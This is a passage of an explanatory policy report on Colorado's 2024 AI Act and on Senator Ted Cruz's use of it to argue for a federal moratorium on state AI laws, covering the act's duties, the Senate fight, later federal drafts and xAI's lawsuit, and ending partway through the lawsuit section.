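# Ted Cruz's use of the Colorado AI Act to argue for a moratorium on state AI laws

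## What did Colorado's 2024 AI law require?

Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chairs the U.S. Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. In 2025 he asked Congress to bar states from enforcing their own artificial intelligence laws for ten years, citing a 2024 Colorado law as an example of the harm he said such laws do. The Senate struck the proposal from that year's budget bill on July 1, 2025 (Hung 2026, *State Autonomy in AI Governance*).

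Preemption means that Congress overrides state law with federal law. A moratorium is a ban for a fixed period, in this case on enforcing state AI laws. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, explained in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* (2025) that states could have kept passing AI laws but could not have enforced them for ten years. She listed the Colorado law among those the moratorium would block.

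Colorado's 2024 AI law is Senate Bill 24-205, usually known as the Colorado AI Act. Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader of the state Senate, introduced it on April 10, 2024, and Democrats Brianna Titone and Manny Rutinel sponsored it in the House, according to Colorado Capitol Watch's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Rodriguez closely followed a Connecticut bill by Senator James Maroney, according to *The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act* (Rice, Lamont and Francis, 2024), a brief for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. The bill passed the Senate 23 to 11 and the House 41 to 22, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 17, 2024, but published his doubts about it the same day.

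The act formally took effect on signing, but its duties were to start on February 1, 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) reported that Colorado postponed that date and then, in May 2026, replaced the whole act before the new date arrived. Companies therefore never had to carry out the original duties.

### What the act covered

The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) fills nineteen pages of the state's session laws and mostly concerns "high-risk" AI systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends on what a company uses it for, regardless of the system's size or power.

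The act defines a high-risk system as an AI system that makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in making one. A consequential decision is one with a "material legal or similarly significant effect" on whether a Colorado resident gets any of eight things, or on their cost or terms: education, employment, financial or lending services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services.

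Under the act, a factor is a "substantial factor" if an AI system generated it, it assists in making the decision, and it can change the outcome. The act can therefore cover a system even when a person makes the final decision. For example, software that ranks job applicants is high-risk if a recruiter uses the ranking as a basis for choosing among them.

The law excluded any system that a company intended only for a narrow procedural task, and any that looked for patterns in past decisions and was not meant to replace or influence a finished human assessment without sufficient human review. It also excluded a long list of ordinary software, including calculators, spreadsheets, spell-checkers, spam filters and video games. The list included chatbots that answered questions if they operated under a policy against discriminatory or harmful content. Software on the list lost its exclusion if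 it made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one. Rice and colleagues observe that critics might call such a list redundant, but they think the sponsor probably wanted to head off complaints that the bill was too broad.

The act places duties on developers and deployers, both defined as people or companies doing business in Colorado. A developer builds an AI system, or deliberately changes one in a way that creates a new and reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. A deployer uses a high-risk system. One firm can be both, and a deployer that alters a product it bought may become a developer without planning to. Neither definition has a minimum size or revenue, which Rice and colleagues contrast with state privacy laws.

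The law aimed to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which it defined as the use of an AI system that results in "unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavors" a person or group because of a protected characteristic. These characteristics include age, race, color, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex, disability, genetic information, reproductive health, veteran status, limited proficiency in English, and any other characteristic that state or federal law protects.

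Differential treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, such as when a hiring tool marks down women for being women. Differential impact occurs when a seemingly neutral rule burdens one protected group much more than another. Rice and colleagues read the definition as covering both. The word "unlawful" narrows it, because a gap between groups counts only if some law forbids it. Rice and colleagues suggest that Rodriguez may have chosen the word to apply existing civil rights law to AI without expanding that law. The National Association of Attorneys General's *A Deep Dive into Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act* and Estrada's (2025) law journal article *Artificial Authority* both omit the word when they paraphrase the definition.

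The definition of algorithmic discrimination excludes a company's use of a high-risk system solely to test itself, whether to find and prevent discrimination or to make sure that it complies with the law. It also excludes using such a system solely to widen a pool of applicants, customers or participants in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". Finally, it excludes private clubs that are not in fact open to the public, by reference to the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

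### The duties

The law required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The developer's duty, unlike the deployer's, covered only risks from the system's "intended and contracted uses", so a vendor was not responsible if a customer used the product for a quite different purpose. Rice and colleagues stress that the law imposed a duty of care, not a prohibition. A 2024 California bill and an earlier District of Columbia bill would have banned algorithmic discrimination outright, whereas an enforcer in Colorado would probably have asked whether the company's precautions were reasonable in the circumstances. Estrada likens this to negligence, the ordinary standard in accident cases.

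The developer's other duties were mostly about information. It had to give each deployer a general statement of the system's foreseeable uses and its known harmful or inappropriate ones. With that went documentation on:

- the type of data used in training, in high-level summary, and how the developer had checked the data for bias;
- the system's purpose, benefits, intended outputs and known limitations;
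- how the developer had evaluated the system for performance and for discrimination before offering it;
- what it had done to reduce the risks, and how a person should use and monitor the system.

The developer also had to supply, as far as feasible, whatever the deployer needed to carry out its own assessment. The developer had to summarize, on its website or in a public inventory, the types of high-risk system it offered and how it managed the risk of discrimination. It could withhold trade secrets and information whose release would put its security at risk.

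A deployer had to run a risk management program that specified the principles, processes and personnel it used to find and reduce the risk of discrimination, and had to review the program regularly. The program had to be reasonable given the company's size, the systems it used and the sensitivity of its data. The legislature's benchmarks were the AI risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, but it also allowed others at least as strict.

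The deployer also had to complete a written impact assessment, covering one system or a comparable set, at least once a year and within ninety days after a substantial modification became available. The assessment had to describe the system's purpose, inputs and outputs, analyze the risk of algorithmic discrimination and the steps taken against it, list any metrics used to judge performance, and explain how the company monitored the system in use. An assessment written for another law counted if it was reasonably similar. The deployer had to keep these records for at least three years after it last deployed the system. Separately, it had to check every year that the system was not causing algorithmic discrimination.

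The act prescribes no particular test for that check, leaving the choice of method to the company. Rice and colleagues describe this approach as flexible, but they also report civil society groups' objection that companies could too easily declare their own systems fair. New York City, by contrast, requires specific audits of automated hiring tools, and critics have called the city's metrics undeveloped or inappropriate.

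Before a consequential decision about a consumer, the deployer had to tell the person that it was using a high-risk system, what the system was for, what kind of decision was being made and how to contact the company. It also had to mention any right to opt out of profiling under the Colorado Privacy Act. After an adverse decision, the deployer had to give the person the main reasons, including how and how much the system had contributed, what type of data it had processed and where the data came from. The person could then correct wrong personal data and appeal. The appeal had to allow for human review if technically feasible, unless an appeal was against the person's interest, for example because delay might endanger a life.

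These notices had to be in plain language, in every language the deployer normally used with its customers, and in a form accessible to people with disabilities. The deployer also had to publish a statement on its website describing its high-risk systems, how it managed their risks and what information it collected. Anyone offering an AI system meant to interact with consumers, even one that was not high-risk, had to make sure consumers knew it was AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonable person.

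The law also required deployers to notify the state attorney general within ninety days of discovering that their system had caused algorithmic discrimination. Developers had ninety days to warn the attorney general and all known deployers after their own testing showed that a system had caused, or probably caused, discrimination, or after a deployer sent them a credible report of it. The attorney general could also demand a company's documentation, which was exempt from the state's open records law.

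### Presumption, exemptions and enforcement

A company that complied with its duties under the law, and with any rules the attorney general added, would have gained a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care. In a lawsuit, the court would have assumed that the company had been careful unless the attorney general proved otherwise. The paperwork was mandatory whether or not a company wanted this protection.

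The act also gave a defense to a company that had violated it and then fixed the violation. The company had to prove that it had found the violation through feedback it had invited, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the system fail) or internal review, and that it was otherwise following a recognized risk framework.

The law partly exempted small deployers. A business with fewer than fifty full-time-equivalent employees could skip the risk program, the impact assessments, the annual review and the website statement if it met certain conditions. It could not train the system on its own data, and any further learning by the system had to use data from other sources. It also had to keep to the uses the developer had disclosed and give consumers any adequate impact assessment the developer had provided. It still had to use reasonable care, provide the notices, give reasons for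 a refusal, allow consumers to correct data and appeal, and make the ninety-day report. The law had no equivalent exemption for small developers.

Other exemptions covered some businesses and systems that were already regulated. Insurers subject to Colorado's rules on algorithms in insurance counted as fully compliant, and so did banks and credit unions whose regulators examined them under requirements at least as strict as the act's. Systems that a federal agency such as the Food and Drug Administration had approved were exempt. Anyone relying on an exemption had to show that it applied.

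Only the attorney general could enforce the act. A violation counted as a deceptive trade practice under Colorado's consumer protection law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to the National Association of Attorneys General. Individuals could not sue under the act, but they kept any claims they had under other laws.

### A refused loan

Suppose a non-bank finance company with 200 employees makes car loans in Colorado. It buys a model that scores applicants from 0 to 100 based on their income and payment history, and its loan officers normally refuse anyone who scores below 60. Because the score helps decide who gets a loan and can change the outcome, the model is a high-risk system under the law. The company that made the model is a developer, and the lender is a deployer.

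Before the first application arrives, the maker must evaluate the model and give the lender documentation covering the kinds of data that went into it, its weaknesses, how the maker checked for discrimination and how loan officers should use the score. The maker must also post a public summary. The lender must set up a risk program, complete an impact assessment and publish its own statement.

When a woman applies for a loan, the lender must tell her before deciding that a scoring model will play a part, describe the model in plain language and give her a contact. The model's maker has no direct duty to her at this stage. She scores 52, and the lender refuses her. It must then tell her that the score was a principal reason and how much it counted, that the model used her income and payment history, and that the payment history came from a credit bureau. She finds that the bureau still lists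 as open a debt she paid off two years ago. The lender must let her correct the error and appeal, with review by a person where technically feasible, but the act does not entitle her to the loan.

The lender does not have to report a single refusal. But if its annual review finds that the model unlawfully turns down applicants from one ethnic group more often than other applicants with the same repayment record, the lender has ninety days to notify the attorney general. The act does not require it to tell the maker. If the lender does send the maker a credible report, the maker has ninety days to warn the attorney general and every other lender it knows to be using the model.

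If the lender had employed 30 people instead of 200 and had not trained the system on its own data, it could have skipped the risk program, the assessment and the annual review, as long as it met the other conditions. The woman would still have had the same rights to notice, reasons, correction and appeal. If the lender had ignored those rights, she could have complained to the attorney general, but only the attorney general could have taken the lender to court under the act.

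## What did Cruz say about the law, and what was he asking Congress to do?

Cruz briefly criticized the Colorado law in an interview on June 28, 2025, and again at a conference on September 16. In June he was trying to save the moratorium from defeat in the Senate, and by September he had moved on to a wider plan for federal AI legislation.

### Before the moratorium

In July 2024, about two months after Polis signed SB 24-205, Cruz was the senior Republican on the Democratic-controlled Senate Commerce Committee. The committee was about to take up several federal AI bills, and he thought many of them went too far. In his prepared remarks, published in the committee's *Sen. Cruz: Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, he contrasted European "micro-managing" of AI companies with American entrepreneurial freedom. He accused large AI companies of exaggerating their products'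 dangers to win rules that would protect them from competitors, and he called the existential dangers "all theoretical". He said heavy regulation would drive innovation to China. He wanted Congress to keep AI legislation "incremental and targeted", and he offered the Take It Down Act as a model. That bill, which he sponsored with the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar, targeted fake explicit images of real people.

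Cruz did not mention Colorado. He criticized the Biden administration's executive actions and the bills before the committee. The only state measures he brought up were those keeping children off social media, which he cited in support of his own bill.

By May 2025 Republicans held the Senate and Cruz was chairman. On May 8 he held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), a business lobby, praised him that day for opposing "heavy-handed regulation". On May 9 he posted on X that more AI regulation would stifle innovation, and that without small AI companies the technology giants would corner the market. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news service, reproduced the post in its report on the June interview.

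### The ban and the broadband money

The moratorium began in the House of Representatives, as part of the budget bill that President Donald Trump called the One Big Beautiful Bill. The House version was a ten-year ban that applied to every state. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposed the moratorium, writes in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* that the ban covered state laws that would "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI but allowed laws that would "facilitate" it. The center adds that the House made a narrow exception for criminal laws.

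A plain ban would have been hard to pass in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to advance and Republicans had 53 seats. A reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority, but the Senate's Byrd Rule limits it to provisions that directly concern the budget, and the ban neither raised nor spent federal money. The Texas Tribune reported on June 27, 2025 that Cruz made the ban a condition of funding to meet this rule. The bill would create a $500 million fund for AI infrastructure that states could use only if they gave up regulating AI for ten years.

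The money would go through the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which has about $42 billion in federal funds to extend internet service. The Center for American Progress argues that Cruz's first text mentioned BEAD only in passing and would have bound every state, whether or not it took the money. That text also dropped the House's exception for criminal laws. Cruz tied the ban more closely to the funding after the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, raised concerns.

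Opponents then disputed how much money was at stake. Cruz's committee called the program "new" and "optional" and put it at $500 million. Cantwell said the text endangered a state's entire BEAD funding. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*, she explained that this could happen even under the final compromise, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could refuse to approve a state's broadband plan until the state added the new money, which came with the moratorium attached. She thought the risk was greatest for funds that the government had not yet allocated or had taken back.

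If Cruz was right, Colorado could turn down its share of the $500 million and still enforce SB 24-205, but if Cantwell was right, keeping the law might cost the state rural broadband money it had been counting on well before anyone proposed a moratorium.

The parliamentarian eventually accepted the provision as budgetary. "The issue is settled," Cruz said in *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support for Commerce Committee's AI Provision*, a release from his Senate Commerce Committee. The release also included statements from supporters, one of which named Colorado. The Club for Growth, a conservative group that campaigns for low taxes and light regulation, wrote that "states like California & Colorado shouldn't regulate AI to death". The other supporters mostly complained of a "patchwork", meaning many different state laws that one company must obey, and said that small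 firms would suffer most. The National Retail Federation also wanted the pause, but added that there was "much to learn from the states already regulating AI".

### "The left's DEI police"

By the last weekend of June, Republican senators Rand Paul of Kentucky, Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee all opposed the provision, the Tribune reported, and nearly all Democrats were expected to vote against it. In Cruz's home state of Texas, Governor Greg Abbott had just signed a broad AI law, which would probably have put the state's share of the new fund at risk.

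In an interview with the Daily Caller News Foundation on Saturday, June 28, Cruz talked mostly about China. If America lost the AI race, he said, "the Chinese communists will have the dominant economic position" for a generation. He compared the moment to the early internet, when President Bill Clinton chose light regulation and Europe did not, and he credited Clinton's choice for the success of American technology companies. He predicted that Democratic attorneys general, who were already suing Trump, would sue AI startups too if their states could write AI rules.

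He then gave two examples of harmful state legislation: a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, had vetoed, and the Colorado law, which Cruz said "turns AI into the left's DEI police". DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion, the usual name for programs that aim to help underrepresented groups. The article does not quote him on any particular duty in SB 24-205.

Later in the interview, he warned Republicans against voting to remove the moratorium. He called such a vote "a massive gift to communist China". He added that any senator who voted that way should buy a T-shirt supporting the "DEI speech police", because people who asked an AI how to get to Safeway, a supermarket chain, would instead get directions on sex transition surgery for their child. He presented this as a consequence of the vote and did not tie it to a provision of Colorado's law or any other state's.

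### Which laws the moratorium would have stopped

Blackburn worried mainly about Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects people's voices and likenesses from imitation. Cruz told the Daily Caller News Foundation that the act was safe because "any law of general applicability is not covered". A generally applicable law, such as a ban on fraud, regulates conduct whether or not anyone uses AI to carry it out.

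SB 24-205's main duties applied only to companies that built or used high-risk AI systems, so a lender whose staff made every decision by hand had none of them. After the moratorium's final revision, Cantwell still listed the act among the laws it would override. The final text exempted laws on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and a violation of SB 24-205 counted as a deceptive trade practice. But the exemption probably would not have protected the act, because it covered only generally applicable laws and the act regulated only AI.

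In the earlier example of the refused car loan, under the moratorium the lender would no longer have had to give the applicant the AI notice, explanation of the score's role, and appeal that the act required. By Cruz's account of the exemption, ordinary civil rights law would still have applied if the lender had refused her because of her ethnicity.

Cruz's opponents doubted that the exemption was so clear-cut. To qualify under the final version, a general law also had to deal with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden", and Cantwell expected companies to claim such a burden whenever anyone sued them. She also thought that Arkansas's restrictions on robocalls, in place since 1981, would fail the test of general application because they treat automated dialing differently from dialing by a person. Jonathan Skrmetti, Tennessee's Republican attorney general, saw promise in the revisions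 but wrote on X that the "broad definitions and broad preemption" still put the ELVIS Act at risk. SB 24-205 fell within the moratorium on either side's reading, but these objections suggest that the provision also covered laws well beyond the kind Cruz used as his example.

### Five years, then nothing

In the interview, Cruz dismissed Blackburn's request for a two-year pause. Within days, the two agreed on a five-year pause with the exemption quoted above, which names child safety, voice and likeness. Blackburn then turned against her own amendment, saying that until Congress passed protections of its own, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens".

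On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium. Cruz voted to remove his own provision, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. The count is therefore a poor measure of senators' views on preemption. The Center for American Progress, which opposed the moratorium, wrote that it failed because of how its drafters had changed it to fit the budget rules, and "not because almost all U.S. senators oppose a ban on state AI laws".

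### The September 2025 framework

Cruz came back on September 10, 2025 with a framework for AI legislation and a first bill, the SANDBOX Act. He listed five aims in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz: AI Policy Should Harness the Power of American Ingenuity*:

- to speed up innovation and the building of AI infrastructure;
- to protect free speech, especially from foreign governments;
- to prevent a patchwork of burdensome AI rules, "including often-conflicting state AI regulations";
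- to stop harmful uses such as scams against the elderly;
- to defend human dignity, including through bioethics.

Preemption falls under the third of these. Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* reported that Cruz planned to clarify federal standards in a way that would probably override state laws, but did not say what the standards would contain. At that day's hearing, he asked Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, about preemption. Kratsios called the differing state laws "anti-innovation" and said they favored big companies that could afford to comply. At the same hearing, Blackburn defended the states for acting where Congress had not.

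The SANDBOX Act is about federal rules. A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a product under relaxed rules and government supervision. Under Cruz's bill, a company that develops or uses AI could ask for a waiver or modification of a federal regulation that stood in its way. Kratsios's office would coordinate the requests, and the agencies responsible for the rules would evaluate them. The applicant would have to explain the expected benefits, list the foreseeable risks and argue that the benefits outweighed them. An agency that agreed would have to identify how consumers would be protected.

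The government could grant a waiver for two years at a time, under a written agreement that made the company responsible for reducing risks to health and consumers. The company would have to report any incident that caused harm, and injured consumers could still sue for damages. Every year the office would ask Congress to repeal or amend rules that the program had shown to be unnecessary for safety, so a temporary waiver could lead to a permanent change. Public Citizen, a consumer group, told Roll Call that the bill treated Americans as "test subjects". NetChoice, whose members include Google and Meta, welcomed it.

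The bill would not have affected SB 24-205. The CHRO Association, which represents heads of human resources, pointed out that it "does not preempt state AI regulations" and that companies would still face the patchwork of state rules. If a federal agency had exempted the car lender from one of its rules on credit notices, the lender would still have had to give its customers the notices Colorado required. Cruz said that a sandbox was "NOT a free pass" and that conduct illegal without AI would remain illegal with it.

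Neither those remarks nor the accompanying press release, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*, mentions Colorado. Six days later, at Politico's AI & Tech Summit in Washington, Cruz said that Colorado's law requires audits of algorithms to ensure that their outcomes meet diversity, equity and inclusion goals, according to MeriTalk, which covers government technology. This is the reporter's paraphrase, so it is weaker evidence of his exact claim than the June quotation, but it is more specific because it describes something the law supposedly requires. Cruz's staff left the Colorado remark out of the highlights they published from the event, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*.

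At the summit, Cruz also answered the charge that a Republican who believes in states' rights should not override state law. He called himself "a ferocious believer in federalism" but said that the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between states, and that contradictory rules from every state and city would make compliance unworkable. His argument supports Congress's power to preempt state laws but does not establish what national rule Congress should adopt, and Cruz had not yet proposed one.

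### The 2026 drafts and the change of Senate control

In November 2025, House Republican leaders considered putting preemption into the annual defense bill, and Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws the next month. Colorado's leaders were divided. The Reason Foundation reported that Polis favored overriding state law for several years while Congress wrote a national one. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE: AI Moratorium Comment*, the state's attorney general opposed broad preemption until a federal framework existed.

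In June 2026 two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years it would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not those on use or deployment, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). That is much narrower than Cruz's moratorium. Colorado had already replaced SB 24-205, but the draft would have left that law's duties on deployers, such as notices and appeals, in place. Only its duties on developers could have been challenged as preempted. The draft would also put federal safety requirements on the largest developers, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. Safety groups still objected to the preemption, and within a week Roll Call's *Rush to regulate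 AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that a leading House Democrat had undercut the plan.

Cruz was working on a separate Senate bill with Klobuchar and the majority leader, John Thune. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarized its reported terms in mid-September. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks, the government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge that decision in court. The draft would also override state AI laws, but the negotiators had published no text, so it was impossible to tell whether those included laws on hiring or lending.

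Cruz's position had shifted since July 2024, when he dismissed such dangers as theoretical. The senators were considering whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). This mechanism is close to the one in Colorado's SB 24-205, which required reasonable care and let the state attorney general demand a company's documents, though that law aimed to prevent discrimination rather than catastrophe.

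The talks soon ran into a dispute over how far the bill should go, Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*. By September 29 the negotiations were at a standstill. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that any committee vote would now have to wait for the lame-duck session, between the November election and the new Congress. "I'm frustrated by that," he said.

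Democrats then won the Senate with a net gain of four seats, for a majority of at least 51 to 49, according to Scripps News' *Democrats win control of U.S. Senate, reclaiming majority from Republicans* (2026). They take over when Congress convenes on January 3, 2027. Cruz was still chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee in early December, when Cantwell wrote to him to request a hearing, as the committee's *Cantwell Requests Senate Banking & Commerce Committees Jointly Convene Public Hearing* (2026) shows. Because the majority party holds the chairmanships, he will lose his in January, and Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, is next in line. In October, she released her own AI framework, built around federal testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

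Cruz will then no longer decide which AI bills the committee votes on. He will still have some influence over preemption, because Democrats with 51 seats would need nine Republican votes to advance any AI law outside a budget bill.

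## Does the law do what Cruz said it does?

Cruz made three claims that can be checked against SB 24-205 and other states' laws. He said that Colorado used audits to make AI serve diversity goals, which exaggerates the act's actual duties. He suggested that laws of this kind would change what a chatbot tells people, but this has almost no basis in the act's text. He also said that state AI laws contradict one another. They did differ in 2025, but it is hard to find two that a company could not both obey.

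### Diversity goals and audits

Cruz's best evidence is the word "impact". The Colorado General Assembly (2024) defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential treatment "or impact", so a lender's model could meet that definition even if it never used race and nobody meant to treat any group worse. To find out, the lender would probably have to compare results between groups. The act also required the lender to analyze the risk of discrimination in an annual impact assessment and to check every year that the system was not causing any, which many people would call an audit. The definition excluded the use of AI to widen an applicant pool to increase diversity.

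The Justice Department gave a fuller version of this argument in April 2026, when it joined a lawsuit against the act. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's online case record, *xAI v. Weiser*, reproduces the central passage. The department wrote that companies had to monitor outcomes and correct them "without any judicial finding of unlawfulness". It argued that some disparities are inevitable, so a company that feared liability would adjust its system until they disappeared, and "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". This claim about incentives is plausible, because a company cannot always tell in advance which gaps a court would find unlawful, and closing all of them may cost less than defending some of them.

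But the act does not specify what share of loans or jobs any group should get, or how large a gap between groups is too large. Federal hiring guidelines from 1978 do give a number. Under their rule of thumb, a group's selection rate is evidence of adverse impact if it falls below four-fifths of the highest group's rate.

Suppose the car lender from the earlier example approves 70 percent of applicants from one ethnic group and 50 percent from another. That gap alone is not algorithmic discrimination under the act, because the impact must also be unlawful. In disparate impact cases, courts generally ask whether the practice serves a real business need and whether another practice would serve it as well with less harm to the group. If payment history predicts default and nothing else predicts it as well, the lender has a good argument for keeping its score. If the model also uses zip codes,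 and they widen the gap without improving the prediction, the lender should drop them. The lender does not have to approve both groups at the same rate in either case.

Disparate impact liability also predates Colorado's law. The Supreme Court recognized it in employment law in 1971, and Congress wrote it into federal statute in 1991. Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to give such cases low priority, so the idea was already politically disputed when Cruz spoke. His complaint works better as an objection to disparate impact law in general than as a description of something new in Colorado.

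The act did not require an outside auditor either. A company could assess its own system or hire someone else to do it, and the assessment stayed in its files unless the attorney general asked for it. New York City's law on automated hiring tools, by contrast, requires an independent auditor and a public summary of the results.

A law firm's bulletin on JD Supra (2024) described the act under the heading "Law Goes Beyond Current State & Federal Civil Rights Laws". That is correct about procedure, because a company could violate the act by skipping an assessment or a notice even if it had discriminated against nobody. On discrimination itself, the act's use of the word "unlawful" suggests that the legislature added no new prohibition. This is not certain, because the act's list of protected characteristics includes limited proficiency in English, which many civil rights statutes do not name.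 No court ever decided whether listing it made new kinds of treatment unlawful.

The Colorado act required companies to look for unlawful disparities and record what they did about them. Cruz said, in MeriTalk's paraphrase, that audits had to ensure that outcomes met diversity, equity and inclusion goals, but the act contains no such goals.

### What a chatbot may answer

Cruz's Safeway joke was an exaggeration, but it rests on a claim the law's other critics make seriously, that rules against algorithmic discrimination change what AI systems tell people.

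A request for directions to a supermarket involves no consequential decision, because nobody is granting or refusing the user a job, a loan, medical care or anything else on the act's list. The act's main duties therefore do not apply, and at most the chatbot's maker has to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. A question about sex transition surgery comes closer, because health care is on the list, but giving information about an operation is different from deciding whether someone may have it. If an insurer used the same chatbot to help decide whether to pay for the operation, the act could apply.

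The act gave companies a weak incentive to adopt speech rules for chatbots, and Cruz might have objected to that. Chatbots with a policy against discriminatory or harmful content were excluded from the high-risk category, but a chatbot without such a policy was also not high-risk if it played no part in consequential decisions.

A general-purpose model is a harder case. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, says its chatbot Grok is a high-risk system because customers can use it to screen résumés, process mortgage documents and draft hospital discharge summaries. If a recruiter asks Grok to rank five applicants and relies on the answer, the act does cover that answer. xAI would then owe reasonable care for the uses it intended and contracted for. If it retrained the model to meet that duty, answers to unrelated questions might change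 too.

But it would not have to retrain the whole model. xAI itself describes other ways to shape output, such as instructions that a developer gives the model with every query and filters that check an answer before the user sees it. A developer could apply these to a hiring product and leave the public chatbot unchanged. The act might therefore have affected some of Grok's answers about job applicants, a very different use from the Safeway example.

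### Laws that differ and laws that conflict

At the Politico summit on September 16, 2025, Cruz said that contradictory rules would make compliance unworkable. Laws that require different things cost companies money, but they make compliance impossible only if a company cannot obey one without breaking another. Most of the evidence for a patchwork concerns laws that differ, not laws that conflict in this way.

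Both then and at the time of his interview on June 28, Colorado's SB 24-205 was the only enacted state law that imposed a duty of care against discrimination on both developers and deployers across many kinds of decision. Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill, HB 2094, early that year, though the bill covered an AI system only if its output was the principal basis for a decision. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it on March 24, saying that it would burden the industry and that existing laws already dealt with discrimination. In Connecticut, Maroney's bill passed the state Senate in May, but the House never voted on it.

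Other states had chosen narrower rules. In 2024, Illinois amended its civil rights law to bar employers from using AI in ways that had the effect of discriminating and to require them to tell workers when they used it, starting in January 2026. Utah's 2024 law was mostly about telling customers that they were dealing with AI.

Texas, Cruz's home state, had already rejected the part of Colorado's approach that he disliked by the time of his June interview. A legislator there had first proposed a bill much like Colorado's, with duties of care for high-risk systems. The law that Abbott signed on June 22, 2025, six days before the interview, instead bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Under that law, a disparate impact is not enough by itself to prove intent.

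A company that hired people in Colorado, Illinois and New York City would have had to send different notices and pay for an independent audit in New York City, but it could have done all of this at once. The closest thing to a conflict is between Colorado's law and Texas's. If a company responded to Colorado's law by adding points to the scores of one ethnic group, it might be discriminating intentionally under Texas law. But Colorado's law did not require that, and the company could have reduced the gap in other ways, such as dropping the zip codes.

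Cruz had a better case if he was warning about future laws. Virginia was one signature away from enacting a second such law, and a third or fourth might have defined "high-risk" or "developer" differently. But no other state appears to have adopted Colorado's full combination of duties since, and Colorado repealed its own in May 2026. States have kept legislating on other AI matters. Connecticut's CART Act, for instance, has required employers since October 2026 to disclose whether AI played a part in certain layoffs (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026) fairly calls the result fragmentation, though that is a weaker charge than contradiction.

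### The December 2025 executive order

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. Like Cruz, he complained of a patchwork of state AI laws and of ideology in them, and he gave Colorado as his example of the ideology. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), warns that Colorado's law "banning" algorithmic discrimination might push companies to build models that give wrong answers in order to avoid a "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups.

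In the statute, the word "unlawful" comes immediately before the words Trump quoted. Without it, the sentence suggests that Colorado objected to every difference between groups. "Banning" is also too strong, because the act required reasonable care.

Correcting a disparity can make a model's results more or less accurate, depending on what caused the disparity. If a credit bureau wrongly lists paid debts as open more often for one group, fixing the records makes the score more accurate and narrows the gap. If the score is already accurate and a lender raises one group's scores to even out approvals, the predictions get worse. The order's warning about false results applies only to the second kind of correction, which the act did not require.

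An executive order can direct federal agencies but cannot repeal a state law. Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered a problem. He also threatened to withhold broadband money from states with such laws, Fortune (2026) reported. Cruz had tried something similar in the Senate. The White House said it would not target state laws against fraud or laws protecting consumers and children. Colorado's legislature had titled SB 24-205 a consumer protection law.

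### xAI's lawsuit

xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, in federal court in Denver on April 9, 2026. It asked the court to declare SB 24-205 unconstitutional and to stop him from enforcing it against the company. xAI makes its case under four parts of the Constitution:

- Free speech. Building a model involves editorial choices, xAI argues, and the act would force it to change Grok's answers to suit the state's views on subjects such as racial justice.
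- Interstate commerce. The act protects Colorado residents wherever they are, so xAI says that it regulates work done entirely in other states and burdens national commerce far more than it benefits Colorado.
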